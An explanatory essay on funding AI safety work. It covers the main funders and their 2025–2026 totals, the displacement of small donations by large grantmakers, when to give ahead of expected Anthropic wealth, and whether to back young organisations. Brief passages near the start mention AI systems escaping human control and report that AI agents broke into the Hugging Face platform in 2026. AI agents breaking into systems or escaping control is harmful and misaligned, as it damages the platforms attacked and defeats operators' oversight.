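# Funding AI safety: how small donors and new non-profits compare with large established organisations

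## Who funds AI safety work and where small donors fit

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Such harms include people using AI to build weapons or break into computers, and AI systems escaping the control of the people who run them. AI companies do some of this work in-house and several governments run AI safety institutes, but much of it falls to non-profit organisations, which have little to sell and depend mainly on donations. A handful of very large donors supply most of the money. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Thousands of individuals also give, usually less than one researcher's annual salary.

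### What the non-profits do and what they cost

Some of these organisations do technical research. Redwood Research, for example, works on "AI control", which means getting useful work out of a model while preventing it from doing damage, even if it is trying to. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two key outside groups to analyse the breach, as Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Epoch AI collects data on how fast AI is advancing. Policy groups such as the Institute for Law & AI work on the rules that should govern it. Advocacy groups try to move legislators and the public; the Future of Life Institute, for example, pays video makers and other creators to explain the risks. Training programmes turn students and software engineers into safety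 researchers. One of the largest, MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and admits 4–7% of applicants.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that expertise like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He said that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that one does not necessarily want companies to regulate themselves.

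AI safety projects vary enormously in cost. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, had given out 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 2026 for things like small projects, events and travel, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's funders. These grants totalled $3.5 million, an average of just under $3,000. BlueDot's 95 grants to people moving into the field full-time averaged about $59,500. A new organisation costs more. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, offers $200,000 to $2 million to groups at the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million to those at the next, and up to $200 million or more to those ready to grow large.

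Established organisations now have budgets that would have funded the whole field not long ago. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, lists $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The Resolution grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety and about 54,000 times the average BlueDot rapid grant.

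Salaries and computing power account for much of the expense. Some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and research non-profits recruit from the same pool. Experiments on large models also need expensive chips. According to tax returns from a few years ago, total spending was 1.6 times the wage bill at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, and 3.3 times at Redwood.

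### Small donors, large funders and the next dollar

A small donor is an individual who gives up to about $100,000 a year, usually far less, and has no staff to investigate where the money should go. A large funder is a foundation or grantmaking organisation that moves tens of millions of dollars a year or more. The gap between them is so wide that a gift that looks sensible for one can look pointless for the other.

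A hypothetical research group expects to receive $1.5 million next year and could use $2.1 million well. Its *room for more funding* is the difference, $600,000. The first million pays for the founder, the best researchers and the office, and funds the work behind most of the group's findings. Another $10,000 buys computing time for one extra experiment. The *marginal impact* of a gift is the good that the additional money does. Per dollar, it can be much lower than the average so far, which is the basis of the group's reputation. It can also be higher if the group has everything else it needs but lacks one inexpensive thing.

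The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the gift, including who else would have paid. Suppose a donor pays for the computing time for an experiment, and a foundation would have covered it a month later. The gift then brought the experiment forward by a month. The experiment happened because of the donor only if nobody else would have paid for it.

Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that his organisation has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, moving money between its funds until another dollar would do as much good in one as in any other. Such a funder has a *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. Berger added that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above the bar, but became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves,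 which suggests that money was often not the main constraint even for the largest funder.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The figures below come from Manifund, one of the funders, and date from 1 November 2026. They cover only AI safety, as far as Manifund could separate it from each funder's other causes.

| Funder | What it is | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker backed mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1,000m |
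| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit, also active in animal welfare | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund that takes no AI-company money | unpublished | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds paid for by the investor Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
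| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, announced in July 2026 | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation, granting at scale since 2026 | about $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Programme of the German investor Jan Beckers | unpublished | about $10m |
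| Manifund | Open platform where donors and regrantors pick projects | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |

The published 2025 figures add up to about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column adds up to roughly $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54% even though its giving more than doubles.

That fall is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because most of the other 2026 entries are uncertain. Longview's $200 million was an aim in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas. Astralis's figure is a goal for money mobilised, announced in a job advertisement, and that money may not reach anyone before the new year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate. The Tactical Opportunities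 Fund's $40 million is based on private communications, while Manifund's separate grants database lists $25 million for the fund's 2026 giving. SFF's figure is firmer, because SFF has published its recommendations for the year's main round, which total $63 million across 115 grants. If the twelve other funders each gave half the amount in the table, Coefficient's share would be 70%, about the same as before.

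Some money also appears twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot, which makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its grants through Manifund. About $2 million of the first Lightcone Commons round comes from the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund thinks none of this changes the overall picture much, which seems right given the amounts.

Coefficient and SFF share a major donor, Moskovitz, who is paying for $29 million (46%) of SFF's 2026 main round and offered about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. A non-profit with grants from both Coefficient and SFF may therefore appear to have two independent backers while depending largely on one fortune. However, Coefficient no longer distributes only Good Ventures' money. Other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025.

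The $409 million total for Coefficient is the sum of two public grant lists, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly. Those lists are incomplete and omit the Resolution grant. Coefficient reports $351 million for 2025 under a different heading, "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Both figures count commitments in the year Coefficient makes them, but Redwood will spend its $70 million over two years and Epoch its $68 million over three. In a year of large commitments, the totals therefore overstate what the organisations spend.

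### How the money became concentrated

The field began with very little money. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of advanced AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a small group of private donors in those years, with the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor. The donors and researchers knew each other, and many of them shared an outlook. From the early 2010s, that outlook increasingly overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out where money does the most good.

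Large gifts still came one at a time. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $4 million. But by 2021 the field also had two steady funders. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, started funding it in 2015, and Tallinn began giving through SFF in 2019. The Centre for Effective Altruism later estimated that total spending on the field in 2017 was still only about $9 million.

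For a few months in 2022, it looked as though AI safety would have a third major funder. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched its Future Fund in February and put roughly $32 million into AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund closed, and many recipients of money paid after 11 August had to return it. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity with many of the same supporters, said in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

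After FTX collapsed, the field depended more on Good Ventures, which later stopped funding some kinds of work altogether. SFF's annual total stayed between $33 million and $41 million from 2023 to 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants worth $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and in September it expected its total for the year to pass $1 billion.

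In his March 2026 letter, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because its staff might spend their time building up new organisations. Six months later it was on course to triple, which Coefficient's leaders had not expected. The post that reported the change gives two main reasons. The leaders had come to think that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. They also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well, since hiring takes time and more money later cannot make up for a late start. A two-year-old account of which groups are short of funds is therefore probably wrong.

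### The money expected from AI companies

The new donors are mostly people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

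Anthropic's employees may matter as much to AI safety groups as its founders do, since there are 5,300 of them and each will choose which recipients to support. Anthropic matches their gifts of equity with shares of its own. The company told Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, that early hires had a three-to-one match and that roughly half the staff take part in matching.

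Little of this money has arrived yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Gamboa noted in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (2026) that the Public Benefit Fund needed a shareholder vote after the stock market debut. The fund may never be an important source of money for safety non-profits, because Anthropic has named help for people who lose work to AI as one possible use, rules out lobbying and political giving, and says its own safety research will carry on inside the company. Every figure here also depends on a share price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

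Estimates of the total are correspondingly rough. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Ransohoff assumed $370 billion in new charitable assets, with a tenth spent each year. Berger told Smith that this would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually, but less than a tenth of all American giving.

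Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety, but even a small share could change the field. If the Anthropic co-founders gave away a tenth of their pledge each year ($11.2 billion) and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, almost exactly what all the funders in the table are known to have given in 2025. Nobody has promised such a share. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in what follows.

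The OpenAI Foundation is the best available test of how quickly a charity turns valuable shareholdings into grants. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity owned, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, none of which Manifund counts as AI safety money.

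The OpenAI Foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. In early December 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions. The $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets. Much of the money whose destination is public has gone to causes other than AI safety. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American community groups awarded $50 million. In June the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million for "AI resilience", the programme closest to AI safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients and had no way for safety groups to apply.

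### What is open to a small donor

Most of the funders in the table are not looking for gifts as small as $5,000. Coefficient looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and it advises donors who give at least $1 million a year. Macroscopic is not seeking donations. Lightcone Commons has no strict minimum but asks for donors who think they might distribute $50,000 in a round, which only small donors near the top of the range could do. That leaves Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which together expect to distribute $12 million in 2026, well under 1% of the total.

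Small donors can also give directly to an organisation, but no one publishes a figure for how much they give that way. One older indication is the $22.7 million given in 2021 by members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. About a tenth of that money went to causes concerned with the long-term future, including AI safety. The total from individuals today could be several times larger and still be small compared with the sums above. A thousand people giving $5,000 each would add $5 million, or 0.3% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

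Small donors give too little in total to change the field through volume, so any effect they have must come from which projects they fund and when. There is some reason to think their money could matter, because many projects are small. A $3,000 gift, for example, would have covered an average BlueDot rapid grant in full.

Not all such projects find a backer. In the summer of 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33 at about $30,000 each. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from that round, though some may have found money since through Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Funding those 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, or about 350 gifts of $5,000. Coefficient Giving committed about that much every four hours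 in August.

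## What an extra donation does when a large funder already supports the organisation

A donor with $1,000 might prefer an established group with a public record, such as Redwood Research, to an untested applicant. Redwood also has more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving, which might respond to the gift by giving Redwood $1,000 less next time. Donors call this displacement *funging*, from "fungible". In that case, Redwood's budget would stay the same, and the effect of the gift would depend on what Coefficient did with the money it saved.

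### Todd's argument

In *Despite billions of extra funding* (2021), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, argued that small donors should not worry much about displacement. By then, donors had committed about $50 billion to effective altruism, much of it from Bankman-Fried, and some people on ordinary salaries had begun to wonder whether their gifts still did any good.

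Todd's example was a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had recently given CHAI $11 million. If Open Philanthropy does not change its funding in response to the gift, CHAI has another $1,000 to spend. The last $1,000 of the $11 million was presumably worth giving, and the next $1,000 should do almost exactly as much good. If Open Philanthropy instead gives CHAI $1,000 less in the next round, it has $1,000 for another grant meant to protect the long-term future, which should be about as good as the last one it was willing to make. In practice, the response is probably a mix of the two, which should do about as much good as either.

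A small donor can therefore roughly match the value per dollar of the large funder's marginal grants, though not its average grant, with no research beyond looking through its grants database. Todd later illustrated the gap with invented numbers. In his example, donors have $10 billion. The first $1 billion spent buys 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion buys 100 per dollar, and the $100 billion after that buys 10. The donors average 190 units per dollar. Small donors who add another $1 million get 100 per dollar, which is about half the average but the same as the large donors get for their last dollar. A newcomer who added $10 billion instead would average only 19.

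The argument depends on two assumptions, and critics disputed both. The first is that CHAI's next $1,000 would be about as useful as its last. The second is that Open Philanthropy would spend the money it saves soon enough to matter, and on something the donor also values.

### Does the large funder spend what it saves?

A critic who set out that same month to find flaws in Todd's post thought donors should start from the opposite assumption. Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars and full-time staff looking for good organisations, so the critic thought a small donor should wonder why it had not funded a particular group, and that any group it had funded probably did not need more money.

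The critic then asked how a large funder decides its total spending. A funder with a fixed annual budget will spend the displaced $1,000 on something else, as Todd assumed. A funder that pays for everything above a fixed funding bar will not, because it was already going to fund everything else above the bar. A funder with too few staff to investigate grants will also leave the $1,000 unspent, because nobody is free to decide where it should go. The critic thought this third case best described the real situation. Todd's estimate that donors in the movement were giving away only about 1% of their capital a year gave some support to this view.

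Todd replied that the bar is not fixed. Large donors mostly intend to give away a certain share of their wealth. When more money becomes available, they eventually have to make slightly weaker grants, although this may take several years. He agreed that 1% was too low and suggested something like 5% instead. But he expected Open Philanthropy to increase its grantmaking several-fold over the next decade, as it hired people and found more to fund.

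Coefficient Giving has done so in half the time, and it lowered its bar for roughly the reason Todd gave. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced in July that it was halving the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants, mainly because it expected to have much more money in future. Each dollar now has to do as much good as giving $1,000, rather than $2,000, to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

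In AI safety, the critic's account still looks at least half right. Coefficient Giving said in September that it would keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. If it is short of staff time, $1,000 saved on Redwood will stay unspent for now rather than fund one of those proposals. However, busy grantmakers are also less likely to trim a two-year, $70 million grant because somebody gave $1,000. They may never notice a single gift, and would be more likely to take small donors into account at renewal if those donors together provided a sizeable part of Redwood's income.

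### When the organisation cannot hire

A commenter objected to Todd's other assumption, that the next $1,000 does about as much good as the last. Research groups spend most of their money on salaries. If a group has already hired everyone it thinks worth hiring, or as many people as its managers can supervise, the next candidate may be much weaker than the last. Extra money may then sit in the bank until it replaces part of a later grant.

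Todd answered that the value of extra money falls gradually, and that an organisation can nearly always spend 1% more and have a bit more impact. He also wrote that the relevant margin is that of the whole community, which was then giving about $400 million a year, and that an extra $1,000 makes no visible difference to it. The commenter accepted this for global health but still expected the value to drop steeply in research. Todd's argument about the whole community also works only if money moves from a group that cannot use it to one that can, which requires a funder to notice and give less.

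High salaries are not in themselves a problem for small donors. If a researcher costs $150,000, a $5,000 gift will usually not change whether the group can hire one, but about one time in 30 it will supply the last of the money needed. On average, it buys a thirtieth of a researcher. A shortage of good candidates is a problem, because the group may have the money for a researcher but nobody to hire. How much this reduces the value of a gift depends on what else the group can buy. Redwood, whose spending goes well beyond its wage bill, may be able to put spare money into computing, while MIRI has less scope to do so.

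The next dollar can also do *more* good than the funder's last one. As another comment on Todd's post noted, a foundation may limit its grants for reasons unrelated to falling value. It may not want a group to depend on it too heavily, or the group may have to satisfy the US rule that public charities get enough of their support from the general public. Open Philanthropy used to say that it typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding. Under a strict limit like this, $1,000 from small donors would allow the foundation to give $1,000 more, rather than displacing its money. But Coefficient is very unlikely to have kept to such a limit across AI safety in 2025, when it accounted for most of the main funders' known giving.

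### Money that nobody spends in time

Even if displaced money is eventually spent, a delay of a few years is serious for a donor who thinks that transformative AI will arrive soon and that philanthropic money will be of little use afterwards. Tristan Cook built a simple model of the loss from such a delay in *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* (2022).

In the model, a large funder spends a constant fraction *f* of its starting capital each year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, arrives after *t* years and makes money useless. By then the funder has spent *f* × *t* of its capital, or all of it if *f* × *t* is more than 1. If a small donor gives $1 to a charity that the funder would otherwise have paid for, the funder has an extra $1. Only the part of that dollar spent before AGI does any good, which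 is 40 cents if the funder spends 4% a year and AGI is ten years away.

Since nobody knows *f* or *t*, Cook used probability distributions. The AGI forecasts, from the prediction site Metaculus, were a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2039. Cook modelled Open Philanthropy's global health budget and estimated its past spending at 2–5% of assets a year. Open Philanthropy had said in July 2022 that 8–10% would be best, and Cook's distribution included about a one in five chance that it would reach that rate. In the model, Open Philanthropy would on average spend about 55% of displaced money in time. With a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2030, the figure fell to about 35%.

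This changed which charities looked best for a small donor. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, compares them with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Open Philanthropy expected the weakest charities it supported through GiveWell to do seven or eight times as much good per dollar as those cash gifts. Multiplying by 55% reduces that to about four times as much. A small donor would do more good by giving to a charity rated between five and seven times, just below the level Open Philanthropy would fund.

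Cook was confident that the effect was real but thought the model probably exaggerated it. One commenter objected that AGI might take years to transform the economy, which would give the funder time to spend the rest of its money. Cook added a roughly 40% chance of such a slow transition to the model, and the result rose by about five percentage points.

Both of the model's inputs have changed since 2022. Spending is much faster. Berger reported that Coefficient's total giving rose by more than half in 2025, and Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", which would eventually use up their fortune. In global health, the area in Cook's example, Coefficient had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and raised that to $1 billion in July. The commitments in *$3.5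 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) then brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion.

The estimate depends only on the yearly spending rate multiplied by the years left, and the years left may have fallen too. A funder that spends 4% a year for 14 years uses 56% of its money, as does one that spends 8% a year for seven years. Coefficient is also giving more largely because it expects to have more to give, so its spending rate has probably risen less than the dollar amounts suggest. If a funder's budget triples while its fortune doubles, its spending rate rises by only 50%. So 55% is still a usable guess, though 35% or 90% would not be surprising.

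Two details of Cook's analysis are out of date. Cook assumed the funder would never change its pace of spending, but Coefficient now cites shorter timelines as one reason for spending its global health money faster. Some of the charities Cook had in mind are also no longer below the bar, since GiveWell has lowered its bar from eight to six and Coefficient's new bar is roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units.

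### Putting numbers on a gift

These arguments fit into one formula, with all values measured relative to the good done by the large funder's marginal dollar, which is set to 1.

**Value of the gift = (1 − *p*) × *v* + *p* × *s* × *g***

Here *p* is the chance of displacement, *v* is the value of another dollar at the organisation, *g* is the value of the funder's next grant, and *s* is the share of displaced money that the funder spends in time. Todd's argument amounts to setting *v*, *g* and *s* to 1, which makes the value of the gift 1 whatever the chance of displacement.

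Suppose instead that the chance of displacement is 60% and the funder spends 55% of displaced money in time. Suppose also that the organisation can use another dollar 0.8 times as well as the funder's marginal grantee, and that the next grant is worth 1. The gift is then worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.65, so a donor who gives $1,000 does as much good as the funder with its last $650. The 55% comes from Cook's model of global health money, and the other numbers are illustrative. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

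| Input | In the example | Changed to | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of displacement (*p*) | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
| | | 80% | 0.60 |
| Value of a dollar at the organisation (*v*) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| | | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Value of the funder's next grant (*g*) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| | | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Share of displaced money spent in time (*s*) | 55% | 35% | 0.53 |
| | | 90% | 0.86 |

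Displacement has the smallest effect in the table, although donors worry about it most. It lowers the value of a gift only because a dollar does less after going back to the funder (0.55) than it does at the organisation (0.8). For a group that cannot hire, displacement can raise the value of a gift. If another dollar there is worth 0.3, the gift is worth 0.35 when the chance of displacement is 20% and 0.50 when it is 80%, because the funder will probably find a better use for the money.

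The value of the next grant depends on whether the donor judges it by their own values or the funder's. Todd expected the money saved at CHAI to stay within Open Philanthropy's budget for long-term causes, but that budget also covers preventing pandemics, so $1,000 saved on AI safety could go to that instead. That is fine for a donor who agrees with Coefficient about how the causes compare, but one who thinks AI safety is far more important might value the next grant at 0.4. A donor whose gift displaces the funder's money is in effect steering that money. Abraham Rowe argued in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* (2025) that the impact of people who steer other people's money often depends more on what the money would otherwise have done than on how good the chosen charity is.

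Todd's "roughly match" holds up fairly well when only one assumption fails, since nothing in the table falls below 0.45. It holds up much less well if several fail together. With values of 0.3 at the organisation and 0.4 for the next grant, 35% spent in time and the same 60% chance of displacement, the gift is worth 0.20. A project that no large funder would support then does more good if it is a quarter as valuable per dollar as the funder's marginal grant. With the original numbers, such a project would have to be worth more than 0.65.

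Donors who take other funders' plans into account have an incentive to keep their own plans to themselves. If either a foundation or a group of small donors knows that the other will fill a charity's funding gap, it can spend its money elsewhere. While each waits for the other, the charity cannot hire. Lightcone Commons tries to avoid this by having funders who want the same project share its cost, without anyone committing money in advance.

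### Giving before the new money arrives

Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) compares the value of an extra donation in different years, rather than at different organisations. Kaufman runs a biosecurity project and usually gives away half of his income. In December 2025 he was considering drawing on his savings to give more, because he expected Anthropic employees to start donating large sums.

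Kaufman imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give all of it now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would therefore increase either this year's funding by 9% or next year's by 1%. How much more good it would do this year depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as the budget grows. If every doubling of the charity's budget does an equal amount of good, the $100,000 does about nine times as much good this year as next. If the good done grows with the square root of the budget, it does about three times as much. If the charity could use $10 million as efficiently as $1 million, the timing makes no difference.

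Early money also helps a charity prepare to use later money. Kaufman learned from running his own project that programmes take time to grow, and wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it. Coefficient says it is hurrying its own giving in global health because charities need time to hire and expand, and because they do more good when funding is steady.

A year later, Kaufman's forecast looks good. Anthropic went public seven months before June 2027, the median date in a prediction market he cited, and at five times the valuation he had mentioned. One commenter had thought there was an even chance that it would never go public. Another doubted that the value of a marginal dollar would fall much between 2025 and 2026, because large funders should already have shifted money between years to even it out. Seven months later, Coefficient halved its global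 health bar, explaining that its expectations had changed a lot within a few months.

AI safety funding also jumped. If the main funders give as much in 2026 as Manifund expects, a gift made when Kaufman was writing was more than three times as large a share of total funding as the same gift would be a year later. Little of the increase came from Anthropic's staff. Coefficient had also decided to spend early, and it could spend far more than Kaufman.

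The case for giving now is weaker for a donor deciding in December 2026, because some groups have already had their tenfold increase. If other people's giving to a charity only doubles next year, from $1 million to $2 million, a $100,000 donation equals 10% of this year's amount and 5% of next year's. Giving now is still better, but by a factor of about two instead of nine.

The next increase in funding may also not happen. A commenter on Kaufman's post noted that people under 40 rarely give away millions after a windfall, although Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides charitable accounts for Anthropic's employees, told Pollard that people working in AI "are giving now". A sceptic commenting on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) doubted that effective altruists would have much say over the money, since billionaires usually set up their own foundations or give directly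 to charities they have picked.

Even if the money arrives, it will not reach every organisation. Another of Kaufman's commenters expected research on the inner workings of AI models to benefit, but not Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. Donors whose wealth comes from an AI company have a reason not to fund such a campaign. A donor who supports such campaigns therefore has less reason to hurry to give, because other donors may give these campaigns no more next year.

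A crash in AI shares would reverse the argument. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on the draft reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so the field's main funders could all become poorer at once.

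Kaufman's example can take this risk into account. Suppose that after a crash the charity would get only $500,000 from other people next year, instead of $10 million. Then $100,000 held back would increase its funding by 20%. With a 10% chance of a crash, the expected increase from waiting is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, still well below the 9% from giving now. Waiting would be better only if the chance of a crash were more than about 42%. Even this calculation may overstate the value of waiting, because a crash would probably mean slower progress in AI, and one of the people Chen consulted suggested that safety funding might be worth much less in that case.

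Some philanthropists argue for waiting much longer and letting investments grow. At 7% a year, $1 million becomes $868 million in a century. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* calculated that the $1 million would save about 285 lives if spent on global health today, while the $868 million would save only 96 in 2126, because poor countries would be far richer by then and lives would cost much more to save. Another replied that the larger sum might have a better chance of starting economic growth in a country that was still stagnant. Neither argument helps much if transformative AI is expected within years. An investment would have to grow about ninefold in one year to make up for the delay, using Kaufman's original numbers and assuming that each doubling of the budget does equal good.

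Even so, donors need not give everything away at once. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens calculated that donors should spend at most 3% of their money a year if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by around 2050, and 5% a year for the first decade if it was likely within ten years. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) estimated that funders who spent just over 1% a year could do up to 40% worse than with the best schedule.

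A simpler rule gives faster spending rates. Suppose a donor thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in four years or in ten, wants to spread gifts evenly over the time left, and ignores investment returns. The donor should then spend half the money over four years and the other half over ten, giving 17.5% of the original sum in each of the first four years and 5% in each of the next six.

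Displacement removes much of the benefit of giving early. In an example from Todd's replies to his critic, a large donor plans to give $10 billion over ten years and small donors have $1 billion. If the small donors give it all in the first year, the large donor's best response is to give $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. Total giving is then the same every year, as if the small donors had spread their money over the decade.

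The same thing can happen to Kaufman's $100,000. With a 60% chance of displacement, on average $40,000 of it adds to this year's funding, an increase of 3.6%. The other $60,000 goes back to the large funder. If the funder gives it to the same charity a year later, it adds 0.6% to a budget that is by then ten times larger. Early giving therefore does most for organisations that no large funder supports yet, many of which are young.

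## The case for funding young organisations and the case against it

People who urge small donors to back new projects usually make several claims. Each extra dollar does more in a small budget, which has not yet run into diminishing returns. A *seed grant*, money to start a project, can decide whether the work happens at all. A cheap trial shows whether an idea deserves more money. A project that succeeds becomes an organisation that large funders can expand later. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and they can fail for different reasons.

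### Small budgets and diminishing returns

Suppose, as in one version of Kaufman's example, that every doubling of a group's budget adds the same amount of output:

**Output = *k* × ln(budget)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *k* measures how much the group gains from growing. A $20,000 gift raises a $200,000 budget by 10% and adds *k* × ln(1.1), or 0.0953*k*. The same gift raises a $20 million budget by 0.1% and adds about 0.0010*k*. If *k* is the same for both groups, the gift adds about 95 times as much at the smaller one.

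But the two groups are unlikely to have the same *k*. It depends on the quality of the staff and their ideas, and the larger group probably grew because funders thought highly of both. If the larger group's *k* is ten times as high, the small group's advantage shrinks from a factor of 95 to about 9.5. If it is a hundred times as high, matching the difference in budgets, the gift does about 5% more at the large group.

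Under this formula an extra dollar adds *k* divided by the budget, so a competent funder that equalises marginal returns, as Coefficient has tried to, would tend to give each grantee a budget in proportion to its *k*. No funder does this precisely, and none can do it for groups it has never looked at. A donor can therefore learn very little from a small budget alone. It is a good sign if funders have overlooked the group, but a bad one if they studied it and chose to keep it small.

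The result also depends on the shape of the curve. If output grows with the square root of the budget, the small group's advantage is a factor of about 10 rather than 95, even with equal *k*. For the very smallest projects, returns may increase at first. Half a salary may achieve nothing if the researcher cannot quit a job for it, in which case all the benefit comes from the second half.

### Grants that decide whether a project happens

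EA Funds (2026) argued when it launched the Transformative AI Fund that established organisations can receive large grants only because small first grants got them started. That is true, but someone else might have made the first grant if the original funder had not.

Most projects fall between those that would have happened without a donor's money and those that would never have happened. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* says applicants don't have to show that they couldn't move into AI safety without the money. BlueDot asks what the money would change, such as whether the person could start sooner or work full-time. A donor can make a rough estimate of the difference a gift makes. If a project had a 25% chance of never starting without the gift and a 75% chance of starting three months late, the gift's expected effect is a quarter of a project plus an average head start of just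 over two months.

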